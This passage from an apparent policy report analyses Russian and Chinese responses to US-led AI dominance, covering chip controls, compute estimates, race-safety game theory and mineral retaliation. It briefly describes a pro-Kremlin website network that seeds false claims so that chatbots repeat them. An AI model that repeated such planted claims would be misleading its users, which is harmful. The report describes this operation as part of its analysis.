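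Many of the people who might have improved these models have left the country. Russia's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists had gone abroad that year. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, points to Nebius, a company set up in the Netherlands by the founder of the Russian internet company Yandex. Nebius won a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power, which no company based in Russia could have done under sanctions. Sber's model GigaChat remains a niche product for the domestic market, especially the state.

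Kiselev blames Russia's lag in AI on weak property rights and courts, and argues that countries ruled by a small circle end in technological stagnation. This explains why Russian founders go abroad, but it is too broad as a general rule, since political power in China is also highly concentrated and Chinese models are close to the frontier. The war, the sanctions and Russia's smaller market probably account for much of the difference between the two countries.

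Political control makes Russian AI models less useful. RFE/RL (2025) reports that former president Dmitry Medvedev attacked Yandex because its assistant, Alice, would not answer a question about Ukrainian monuments to the nationalist Stepan Bandera. He called its creator a coward and hinted that the managers should be labelled foreign agents. Developers who face such threats will train their models to avoid awkward subjects.

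Russia has energy, and Putin has ordered large and small nuclear plants for AI. But he conceded that frontier models require giant computing centres and huge investment, and warned that banks lending to such projects might not get their money back.

### Borrowing from China

Russia's easiest way to limit the damage is to use Chinese open-weight models. A Russian company can download one, train it further on Russian text and run it on its own machines. T-Bank, a large private bank, has done this with Alibaba's Qwen. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* concludes that even Russia's most technically sophisticated private institutions now build their AI on Chinese foundations.

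This partly addresses Putin's worry about the button, because nobody in Beijing can switch off a model that runs on a Russian server. But Russia would stop getting improvements if Beijing imposed the export restrictions it was reportedly considering. Russian engineers also inherit whatever values Chinese developers trained into the model. They can change some of its answers, but they rarely have the original training data. They also still need chips, which are in short supply in China too.

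### WAICO and BRICS

Russia can also try to gain influence through organisations the United States does not lead. It was one of the 29 founding members of WAICO, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). In December 2024 Putin announced an AI alliance with national associations from BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China. Such groups could give Russian developers partners and customers, and make it harder for the United States to present its own rules as global rules.

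Groups such as BRICS and WAICO offer Russia less help with compute. Most members want to buy chips and models, and the United States can offer them better ones than Russia can. India and the UAE belong to BRICS but also signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States. WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai, so Russia cannot expect to lead it.

### Military AI from Ukraine

Russia has made more progress in military AI. A drone that recognises a vehicle and follows it in the last seconds of flight needs a small model and a cheap processor, not a frontier data centre. Developers can train such models on combat footage from the war and quickly learn which ones fail. Sokolov finds that Russia is learning to apply lethal automation on an industrial scale despite its lag in AI development. RUSI's *Struggling, Not Crumbling* reports that an official at the defence ministry describes technology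 moving in both directions between civilian and military developers.

Russian forces still depend on imported parts. Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of the Russian military, told World Finance that Russia relies on Nvidia chips for military AI, and that domestic equivalents of simpler hardware are outdated or nonexistent. Using AI in command is harder than putting it on a drone. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes a large effort to standardise military data and software, but finds that institutional problems still limit it. Commanders are supposed to use AI for awareness and analysis but make the decisions themselves.

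These skills could make Russia more dangerous to its neighbours and more useful to China, which has not fought a major war for decades. They would not protect Russian submarines from better sensors or Russian networks from a much stronger cyber power.

### Nuclear threats and new delivery systems

Russia can try to preserve its deterrent with weapons that defences cannot easily stop. In October 2025 Putin announced successful tests of Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile whose very long range would let it fly around defences, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to attack coasts. Both would help against missile defence but less against a disarming strike, because an enemy might find them, or the submarines that carry Poseidon, before launch. Adding mobile launchers and decoys would address that danger more directly. Russia could also prepare to launch as soon as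 it detected an attack, but a false alarm could then start a nuclear war.

Russia can also make threats, which take fewer resources than other responses. Since 2022 Russian officials have repeatedly hinted at nuclear use to discourage Western aid to Ukraine. These hints probably slowed some deliveries, but Western governments still sent tanks and longer-range missiles. In November 2024 Russia published its revised nuclear doctrine and fired a new intermediate-range missile, Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, but the aid continued.

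Russia would find it harder to make a nuclear threat against an AI project credible, because the project would advance through thousands of training runs and chip deliveries, none of which would clearly justify nuclear war. Russia could more plausibly threaten to retaliate for something specific, such as an intrusion into its nuclear command system.

### Disruption and influence in Europe

Covert action lets Russia pressure the bloc while denying responsibility. In July 2024 incendiary parcels caught fire at DHL depots in Leipzig and Birmingham, and Western officials blamed Russian military intelligence. Similar methods could raise the cost of European data centres or discourage governments from hosting them. Europe is also home to ASML, whose machines the whole bloc depends on. In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a former ASML engineer to three years in prison for passing chipmaking information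 to Russia.

Russian influence operations have begun to target AI models as well as people. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, publishes millions of articles that few people read but that chatbots may find and repeat. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Other researchers later found a rate of about 5 per cent, mostly on obscure topics where the chatbots had few better sources. Putin accuses foreign models of having this kind of influence on Russians.

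None of this would stop training in the United States, where most of the bloc's frontier data centres are. If European governments traced sabotage to Moscow, it could push them closer to Washington.

### Obstruction at the United Nations

At the United Nations, Russia prefers bodies that decide by consensus, where one state can block an agreement. In September 2026 its deputy representative, Alexander Repkin, told the Security Council that the Council's Western members might impose a self-interested approach to AI to entrench their superiority. RAPSI's *West Has Taken a Self-Interested Approach to AI* (2026) reports that he wanted discussion of military AI to stay with a group of experts in Geneva, which had just agreed on a working definition of autonomous weapons. Russia has also opposed efforts to move faster. In December 2024 it was one of three states to vote against a General Assembly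 resolution on autonomous weapons, and 166 voted for it.

Russia has also made proposals of its own. On 24 November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft recognising that open-source software and open models can strengthen a country's digital sovereignty. According to SecurityLab's *Neural Networks Should Not Be a Privilege of the Few* (2026), China supported the draft, while the United States objected that it favoured particular technologies. Dmitry Chumakov, another Russian envoy, credited the result to countries that did not want "a handful of states and corporations" to dictate to them (quoted in Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative*, 2026).

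The draft won 79 votes, with 57 countries opposed and 42 abstaining. It still needed approval in December from the full Assembly, whose resolutions do not bind states. The draft also excludes military uses of AI, as Sputnik's Chinese service noted, which leaves both Russia and America free to develop autonomous weapons. A state that cannot match American military AI would gain a lot from binding limits on it, so Moscow may be giving up its best protection to keep the weapons it uses in Ukraine.

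### How much risk Moscow would accept

Russia is a minor developer of frontier AI, as Kiselev's evidence suggests, but it does not need good models to cut a cable, threaten a neighbour or put its nuclear forces on alert. It might also have more reason than China to take such risks, because China can hope to catch up if it waits, whereas Russia will probably fall further behind.

Disrupting the bloc makes sense for a rival only if *dL* is greater than *c*, where *L* is the loss it expects if the bloc gains a decisive advantage, *d* is the amount by which disruption would lower the probability of that outcome, and *c* is the harm it expects from retaliation and escalation. Suppose *L* is 100 for both Russia and China and *d* is 0.1, so that disruption would reduce the expected loss by 10. China might put *c* at 30 and hold back because it has large Western markets to lose, while Russia, which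 has already lost most of its Western trade, might put *c* at 8 and act.

These numbers are only illustrative, and changing them can change the result. If Russian leaders doubt that AI can be decisive and put *L* at 50, disruption is worth only 5 and they hold back too. Putin's statement that the newest AI does not guarantee superiority suggests such doubt, if he meant it. Russia's arsenal is another reason for patience, because a country that can still destroy any attacker does not need to gamble on stopping an American project. If Russian leaders felt secure in their deterrent, they would more likely continue their current harassment short of war. The risk would rise sharply if they came to think they were about to lose that deterrent.

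### The price of being China's junior partner

Relying on China is probably Russia's best option, but it replaces one foreign supplier with another. Beijing could use access to models and chips as leverage over energy prices or Russian policy in Central Asia. Chinese companies also have to weigh Russian orders against the risk of American sanctions, and Russia is a smaller market than the United States.

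Moscow also has less say when the two leading powers negotiate. On 19 November 2026 Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, and said afterwards that they had discussed the threats from AI (Argumenty i Fakty, *Putin Notes Russia's Global Advantage in AI* (2026)). The next day Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to develop AI guardrails bilaterally (RIA Novosti, *Trump Reports Agreement with Xi on AI Safety Measures* (2026)). Russia could come under pressure to follow rules it had no part in writing.

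Russia still has things that China values, including energy, combat experience and votes at the United Nations. China values them most when its rivalry with the United States is intense. Russia therefore has some reason to dislike a US-China agreement on AI, even one that made a decisive American advantage less likely.

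## Racing to catch up

Unlike Russia, China has enough money, engineers and customers to try to make what the bloc refuses to sell it. A policy meant to lengthen the bloc's lead might therefore shorten it by giving China a reason to work harder. Analysts disagree about whether American chip controls have done this, partly because some look at how hard China is trying and others at how much compute it has.

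### How exclusion pays for a domestic industry

Before the controls, a Chinese company had little reason to buy AI chips from Huawei. Nvidia's were faster and came with software that programmers already knew, so Huawei had few customers to fund better chips or find faults in the existing ones. A cut-off gives domestic suppliers customers who cannot buy elsewhere. It also gives the government a security argument for subsidising those suppliers and accepting heavy losses.

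China's national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Local governments also spend on chips, and some of the money is wasted. HSMC, a chipmaker backed by a district government in Wuhan, planned to invest nearly $20 billion but had collapsed by 2021 without producing chips commercially. A government that fears losing its foreign supply has reason to keep spending after such failures, even if cost alone might lead it to stop.

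Beijing also protects demand for Chinese chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, relays a New York Times report that Beijing has been blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy domestic chips. The AI Plus programme of August 2025 adds to demand for chips by aiming for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. On the supply side, the Communist Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, called for "extraordinary measures" to make breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies.

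Huawei has gained the most. Stan (2026) reports in *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump* that the company spends more than $27 billion a year on research and development. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, credits American sanctions with making it more self-reliant and asked reporters to "pass on our thanks" to Trump. Ren would like Americans to think that sanctions backfire, so his thanks are weak evidence that they did.

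### How far behind Chinese models are

One of the more credible estimates of the lag comes from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. In internal discussions in October 2026, its researchers put the best Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones, according to a report in The Information that Parekh summarises. They thought the gap could widen to nine months if Chinese developers could no longer train on the outputs of American models.

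Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed US models by 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, as reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent by October.

These figures are hard to compare. A gap of 3 per cent on a test does not correspond to any fixed number of months, and it can shrink because the leading models have few questions left to get right. Results also depend on the task. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for coding agents, but that does not show it leads on other tasks. Any lag measured in months jumps when an American company releases a new model. Public rankings also leave out models that companies have not released, so the public figures are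 best treated as a minimum estimate of how far ahead American laboratories are internally.

### Why the gap in compute is wider

*China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, an April 2025 commentary republished by RAND, predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year but that the United States would keep a large advantage in compute. The first forecast was somewhat too early, but the second has held up well.

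The research group Epoch AI measured one part of this advantage in November 2026. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images to estimate the computing capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units to estimate how much heat they could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could use. They then inferred from Huawei's sales figures which chips were inside. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

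The estimate is rough, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of that range is only about 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, and China could spread its chips over many smaller sites, so national production is a better guide to the overall gap.

China is far behind here too. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's number, and that its best chip has about one-seventh the performance of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's output of computing power is only about 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030, because export controls deny its manufacturer, SMIC, the lithography machines needed for the densest chips. Memory is another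 bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028.

Chinese models can trail American ones by only months, even though Chinese chips trail by years, because developers have not had to rely on Chinese chips. They bought or smuggled American chips and rented others abroad. They also learned to train more efficiently, although American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying American models (Osmonbekov, *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, 2026). ServerNews' *China Bypasses US Sanctions Through the Cloud* (2026) puts the capacity rented abroad in 2026 at the equivalent of a million H100s, about as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei will make that year.

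In November 2026 Washington moved to close this route, which Anthropic had complained about in May. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres abroad now need a licence if they use advanced American chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, had obtained most of its Nvidia computing power abroad and has dropped a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia.

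### DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek shows how far Chinese chips can replace American ones. On 1 December 2026 it published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode covered the release in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives DeepSeek's figures for live traffic. With very long inputs, users typically waited 0.28 seconds for an answer to begin, then received about 138 tokens (short pieces of text) a second.

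That is fast enough for a commercial service, but DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97 per cent of the input, so the chips had less to do. Each chip handled about 930,000 input tokens a second including stored text, and 26,000 excluding it. DeepSeek also published the code, which makes Ascend chips easier for other companies to adopt and should bring Huawei more customers.

Running a finished model is easier than training one, because training needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models but are only beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is right, China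 could train large models without Nvidia, though at a higher cost.

### Whether the controls sped China up

Beijing wanted its own chip industry before Washington restricted AI chips. The chip fund dates from 2014, and the Made in China 2025 plan set targets for self-sufficiency in chips a year later. Those who think the controls backfired can point out that the fund's largest round followed the controls of October 2022, and that Chinese developers now put serious work into making their models run on Ascend.

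The controls have also deprived China of a lot of compute. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200 chips exported from the United States to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. So far, the controls seem to have made China try harder while still leaving it with less compute than it would otherwise have. It is unclear whether the extra effort will eventually outweigh the loss.

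When the United States relaxed its controls and offered China the H200, Beijing held back imports. This suggests that it wanted self-reliance regardless of the controls, since relaxing them should otherwise have brought a rush of orders. It could equally mean that three years of controls had destroyed Beijing's trust in American supply, in which case the controls did cause its push for self-reliance.

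Comparing products would be more informative, because the United States restricts the most advanced chipmaking equipment more tightly than older equipment. If Chinese suppliers gained market share at the same rate in both, the controls probably added little to a push that was already under way. If they gained much faster where the restrictions were tighter, the controls probably drove some of the progress.

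The November rule provides another test because it affects companies that rented chips abroad more than those that did not. Analysts can watch whether companies such as Moonshot start training on Huawei chips, and how well their models perform. If the lag grew to nine months and stayed there, that would support the view that controls work. If it grew and then shrank as Huawei beat Epoch AI's production forecasts, the controls would have given the bloc some time but left it with a stronger competitor.

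### A model of safety in a race

A race can be dangerous whoever wins it, because each developer may skip precautions to save time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

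A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. Gain and cost balance when:

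*s* = *μ* / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1

With five teams, an enmity of 1 and *μ* at 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The table applies the model's formulas to other cases, with *μ* still at 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
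| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity raises the danger, and so do extra teams in these examples. More surprisingly, so does knowing where rivals stand, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Sarah Kreps is more hopeful about clarity. Her paper in the collection by Kreps and colleagues argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable.

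When every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. This supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a long lead gives the leader time for safety, but only if the bloc can gain that lead without raising enmity. For example, a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.6. If chip controls lengthened the lead to 0.4 but raised enmity to 0.8, safety would fall to 0.5.

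The model assumes that the first AI decides everything, and that teams cannot inspect or sabotage each other or agree to stop. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper published in June, does include sabotage. It starts with a single prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each side to sabotage the other.

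Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. But the threat of later punishment would deter little if one breakthrough could end the game. In Root's model, cooperation becomes possible only when the dangers both countries share, such as misuse and loss of control, build up enough to outweigh the gains from competing.

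### The case against racing and the reply

Tegmark thinks these shared dangers are already decisive. He argues that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so the country that built one first would lose along with everyone else. In his view, both governments have selfish reasons to stop their own companies from building uncontrollable AI and to develop safer, more limited tools instead.

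Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a race leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. They also doubt that a small lead would be decisive, since a system that could overpower today's AI might not overpower a rival system that is only slightly less advanced.

They use these arguments to revise the payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma. The payoff for mutual racing falls from 2 to 1, and the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3, which is also the payoff for mutual restraint. Being left behind still yields 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because a state still never does worse by racing, and it does better whenever its rival races.

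Their case therefore depends on their further claim that restraint makes a rival less likely to race. Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back if the state does, and *r* the probability that it holds back if the state races. Restraint is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 1 + 2*r*. If *r* is 0.3, restraint is the better choice only if *q* is above about 0.53. Cooperation may bring other benefits, which would lower this threshold, but a government would still need some reason to think its restraint would influence Beijing.

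The usual objection to pausing alone is that it lets rivals take the lead. With a lag of three to six months, Chinese developers could probably match today's public American models during a six-month American pause. They would find it harder to move far ahead, because they have much less compute and would no longer have newer American models to learn from. A longer pause would weaken this protection as Huawei produced more chips.

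*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a course that does not depend on China's response. The United States would make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This would probably alarm China less than a bid for dominance, though work on countermeasures can also look offensive.

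### Whether China is racing at all

The case for racing depends on the opponent also racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found in 2025 that neither Chinese rhetoric nor public evidence on investment showed China pursuing an AGI race. This agrees with Chan's view that Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through its economy. The AI Plus targets fit that view well, since they measure adoption and China can meet them with models that are some months old.

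Chinese companies may be racing to catch up with the United States, while their government may care more about adoption. Moonshot planned a $150 million deal for the latest Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek's researchers compare their work with the leading American models.

The same chips can train a frontier model or run an older one in a factory, and Huawei's documents suggest the servers at Horinger can do both. American controls aimed at China's frontier developers therefore also restrict its AI adoption programme, which gives Beijing a reason to build its own chips even if it has no interest in AGI.

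## Retaliation through minerals, technology and market access

China will need years to replace the chips the bloc withholds, but it can hurt the bloc's members within weeks because cars, missiles and chipmaking machines depend on metals refined mostly in China. It can also keep its own AI technology at home and shut American chip companies out of its market. China used all these methods between 2023 and 2026, and it won the clearest American concessions with its mineral controls.

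### Answering one chokepoint with another

Some stages of a supply chain have only one or two suppliers. A state that loses access to one such stage can restrict another that it controls. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this form of coercion "weaponised interdependence". It works best when the product is cheap but hard to replace. A carmaker that cannot get $50 worth of magnets, for example, may be unable to finish a $40,000 car, so the seller gives up far less than the buyer loses.

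Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, fit this description well. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Small amounts of dysprosium and terbium, two of these metals, keep magnets strong at high temperatures.

In 2023 China began responding to the chip controls by restricting mineral exports. It announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium in July and for graphite in October. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, infrared optics and ammunition. The ban made anyone in a third country legally liable for passing these Chinese materials on to American buyers, but Chinese antimony still reached the United States through Thailand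 and Mexico. Liability deters little if officials cannot trace the sales. China's later rules on rare earths would have required foreign sellers to apply for a licence before selling.

### The licences of April 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. The rule applied to every destination. Officials could do as much harm by processing applications slowly as by refusing them. China's magnet exports in May were about 74 per cent lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week that month, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan.

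Washington retaliated in late May by restricting sales of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane to China. After talks in London in June, China agreed to approve licences faster and the United States lifted those restrictions. In July it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 chip to China. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that the H20 was part of the deal on magnets.

Lutnick's remark is the best evidence that pressure over minerals can loosen controls on AI chips. It is not conclusive, because Nvidia had lobbied hard for the sales, and Lutnick had reason to say that America got something in return for approving them.

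### How the October rules reached foreign goods

The next round began on 29 September 2025, when the US Commerce Department extended its export blacklists to any company in which listed firms together own at least 50 per cent. Ten days later China announced its broadest controls yet, as the Chinese trade scholar Cui recounts in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. The new controls covered five more rare earths, refining equipment and battery materials.

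They also included China's first export controls on goods made abroad, according to the law firm Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025). China modelled these on American rules, and even added a 50 per cent ownership test of its own. Under MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), issued by China's commerce ministry, a company outside China would need Beijing's permission to ship magnets, magnet parts or certain chipmaking materials to another foreign country if:

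- Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the item's value;
- the manufacturer had used Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling; or
- the item itself came from China.

A $200 motor would therefore fall under the first test if it contained 20 cents' worth of the listed Chinese metals. The usual American threshold for foreign goods is 25 per cent, or $50 for this motor.

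China would refuse licences for foreign militaries in principle. It would decide case by case on items used to make logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller or advanced memory, or used in AI research with potential military uses. Since almost any frontier model has potential military uses, officials could have delayed parts for most of the bloc's AI supply chain. They would also have learned from the applications which foreign companies depended on Chinese metals and what those companies used them for.

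ASML and other companies prepared for shortages, but the tests for foreign-made goods were not due to take effect until 1 December and never did. The harm to industry came from the April licences, and carmakers suffered most.

### What Washington conceded and what remains in force

Trump first threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff and controls on critical software, but at the end of October he and Xi agreed to a one-year truce. The United States suspended its 50 per cent ownership rule and its port fees on Chinese ships, and halved a 20 per cent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. China suspended its October controls and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. Washington kept its main controls on advanced chips. Trump approved sales of the H200 to China about five weeks later, but it is unclear how much China's mineral controls influenced that decision.

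China kept the rules on its books, and in November 2026 it renewed the suspensions for only two months at a time.

| Chinese control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets (April 2025) | In force |
| Controls on five more rare earths, equipment and battery materials (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Controls on foreign-made goods (October 2025) | Postponed until 11 January 2027 |
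| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users (December 2024) | In force |

A researcher at a commerce ministry institute told Global Times that China's latest renewal of its suspension of export controls on strategic metals showed "continued goodwill and flexibility" (*China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)). Global Rift calls the earlier extension, which covered rare earths, a reminder of "who holds the switch". Both descriptions fit, because a short renewal spares buyers the controls for now but lets China threaten to restore them in the next round of talks.

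### Keeping Chinese AI at home

Beijing has also begun to guard its own AI companies. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out complex tasks by itself. Its founders had started the company in China, then moved its headquarters to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations. On 27 April 2026 China's state planning commission prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement and told the parties to withdraw (Associated Press, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026).

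In *The Meta-Manus deal*, the Beijing lawyer Kenneth Zhou (2026) writes that this is probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase of a Chinese AI company under investment rules that took effect in 2021. The commission gave no reasons. Zhou infers that it gave more weight to where engineers had developed the technology and where the data and founders came from than to the company's Singapore address, and that it did not want to strengthen an American competitor. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that around the same time officials told Moonshot and another developer, Stepfun, to refuse American investment unless they had clearance.

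The order worked, at least formally, and by September Manus was operating independently under its founders (TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026)). But Meta had already absorbed its staff and built its technology into products, and a regulator can't undo what engineers have learned. The decision probably matters more as a warning to other founders. Some observers also saw it as a bargaining chip before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

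China went further in its draft controls of 16 October 2026, which would add 40 technologies to its catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 are in AI, including models, agents and computing clusters.

| Treatment | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Banned | Models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category; agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure |
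| Restricted | Models trained on "important data", whatever their size |
| Simplified licensing | Open-source exports; Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad |
| Outside the controls | Technology already public through open-source releases or papers; use through websites, apps and programming interfaces |

A foreign customer could therefore keep using a Chinese model over the internet, but a developer would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within days, according to an account affiliated with the state broadcaster quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

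Chinese officials gave safety as a reason for the proposed export restrictions, citing AI that writes and alters malicious code, and said the revision was not aimed at any particular country (Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026)). The concern about malicious code is credible after Mythos, but it does not explain why the same draft covers solar technology.

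The AI controls are a weak way to hurt the United States, because American companies already have stronger models and the exemptions cover most foreign customers. The 12 solar technologies may give China more leverage, because countries that want to build their own solar factories often need Chinese know-how. The AI controls make more sense as protection, because if Chinese developers took the lead in some area, Beijing would already have a legal means of denying the technology to others.

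### Pressure on American chip companies

China can also retaliate by restricting access to its market. In May 2023 its cyberspace regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, an American memory maker. In September 2025 the market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law over its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. That month the Financial Times reported that officials had told Chinese technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. On 10 October, the day after the rare-earth announcement, the market regulator opened a case against Qualcomm. The White House said that China agreed under the truce to end its investigations of American chip companies.

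The method relies on those companies to lobby Washington. Nvidia has good reason to do so, since it earned about $17 billion in China in the year to January 2025, roughly 13 per cent of its revenue. But Nvidia already wanted looser controls before China investigated it. Refusing to buy also deprives China of scarce computing power and pleases the Americans who opposed the sales. Purchasing bans therefore do more to keep Huawei's customers from buying American chips than to change American policy.

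### How long each side would need

Each side can eventually do without the other, so each side's leverage depends on how long the other would take to adjust and how much damage would occur in the meantime.

| | If China withholds rare earths | If the bloc withholds chips and tools |
|---|---|---|
| **First serious harm** | Within about two months for some carmakers in 2025 | Gradual, because chips already in China keep working |
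| **Replacement** | A large American magnet plant planned for 2028; new mines often take more than a decade | Huawei about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, on Epoch AI's estimate |
| **Stopgaps** | Stockpiles, redesigned motors, purchases through other countries | Smuggling, renting abroad, more efficient training |

MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner, expects its 2028 plant to raise its magnet capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year. China exported about 58,000 tonnes of magnets in 2024. The Pentagon has guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years because Chinese producers could otherwise undercut it. Heavy rare earths such as dysprosium are a tighter bottleneck than magnet factories, although the Australian company Lynas began separating dysprosium in Malaysia in 2025.

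Replacing the lost supply of either magnets or chips would take several years, but a magnet shortage does damage faster. A factory without magnets stops, while a laboratory without new chips trains smaller models and falls behind slowly. This gives China the advantage in a short dispute. The United States probably has the advantage in a long one, because magnets are a mature product that others know how to make, whereas Chinese chipmakers have to catch up with suppliers who keep improving.

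China also loses leverage when it restricts mineral exports, because buyers look for other suppliers. After China held up rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Tokyo helped to finance the Australian producer Lynas, and Japan's dependence on Chinese supply fell from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent over roughly a decade. Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, is trying to reduce dependence on China on a larger scale. Suppose that a country has two months' stock of Chinese magnets and needs 36 months to replace them. A cut-off would leave it short for 34 months. If it held a year's stock and its partners could supply it after 18 months, the shortage would last six months, and China's threat would be much smaller, though still real.

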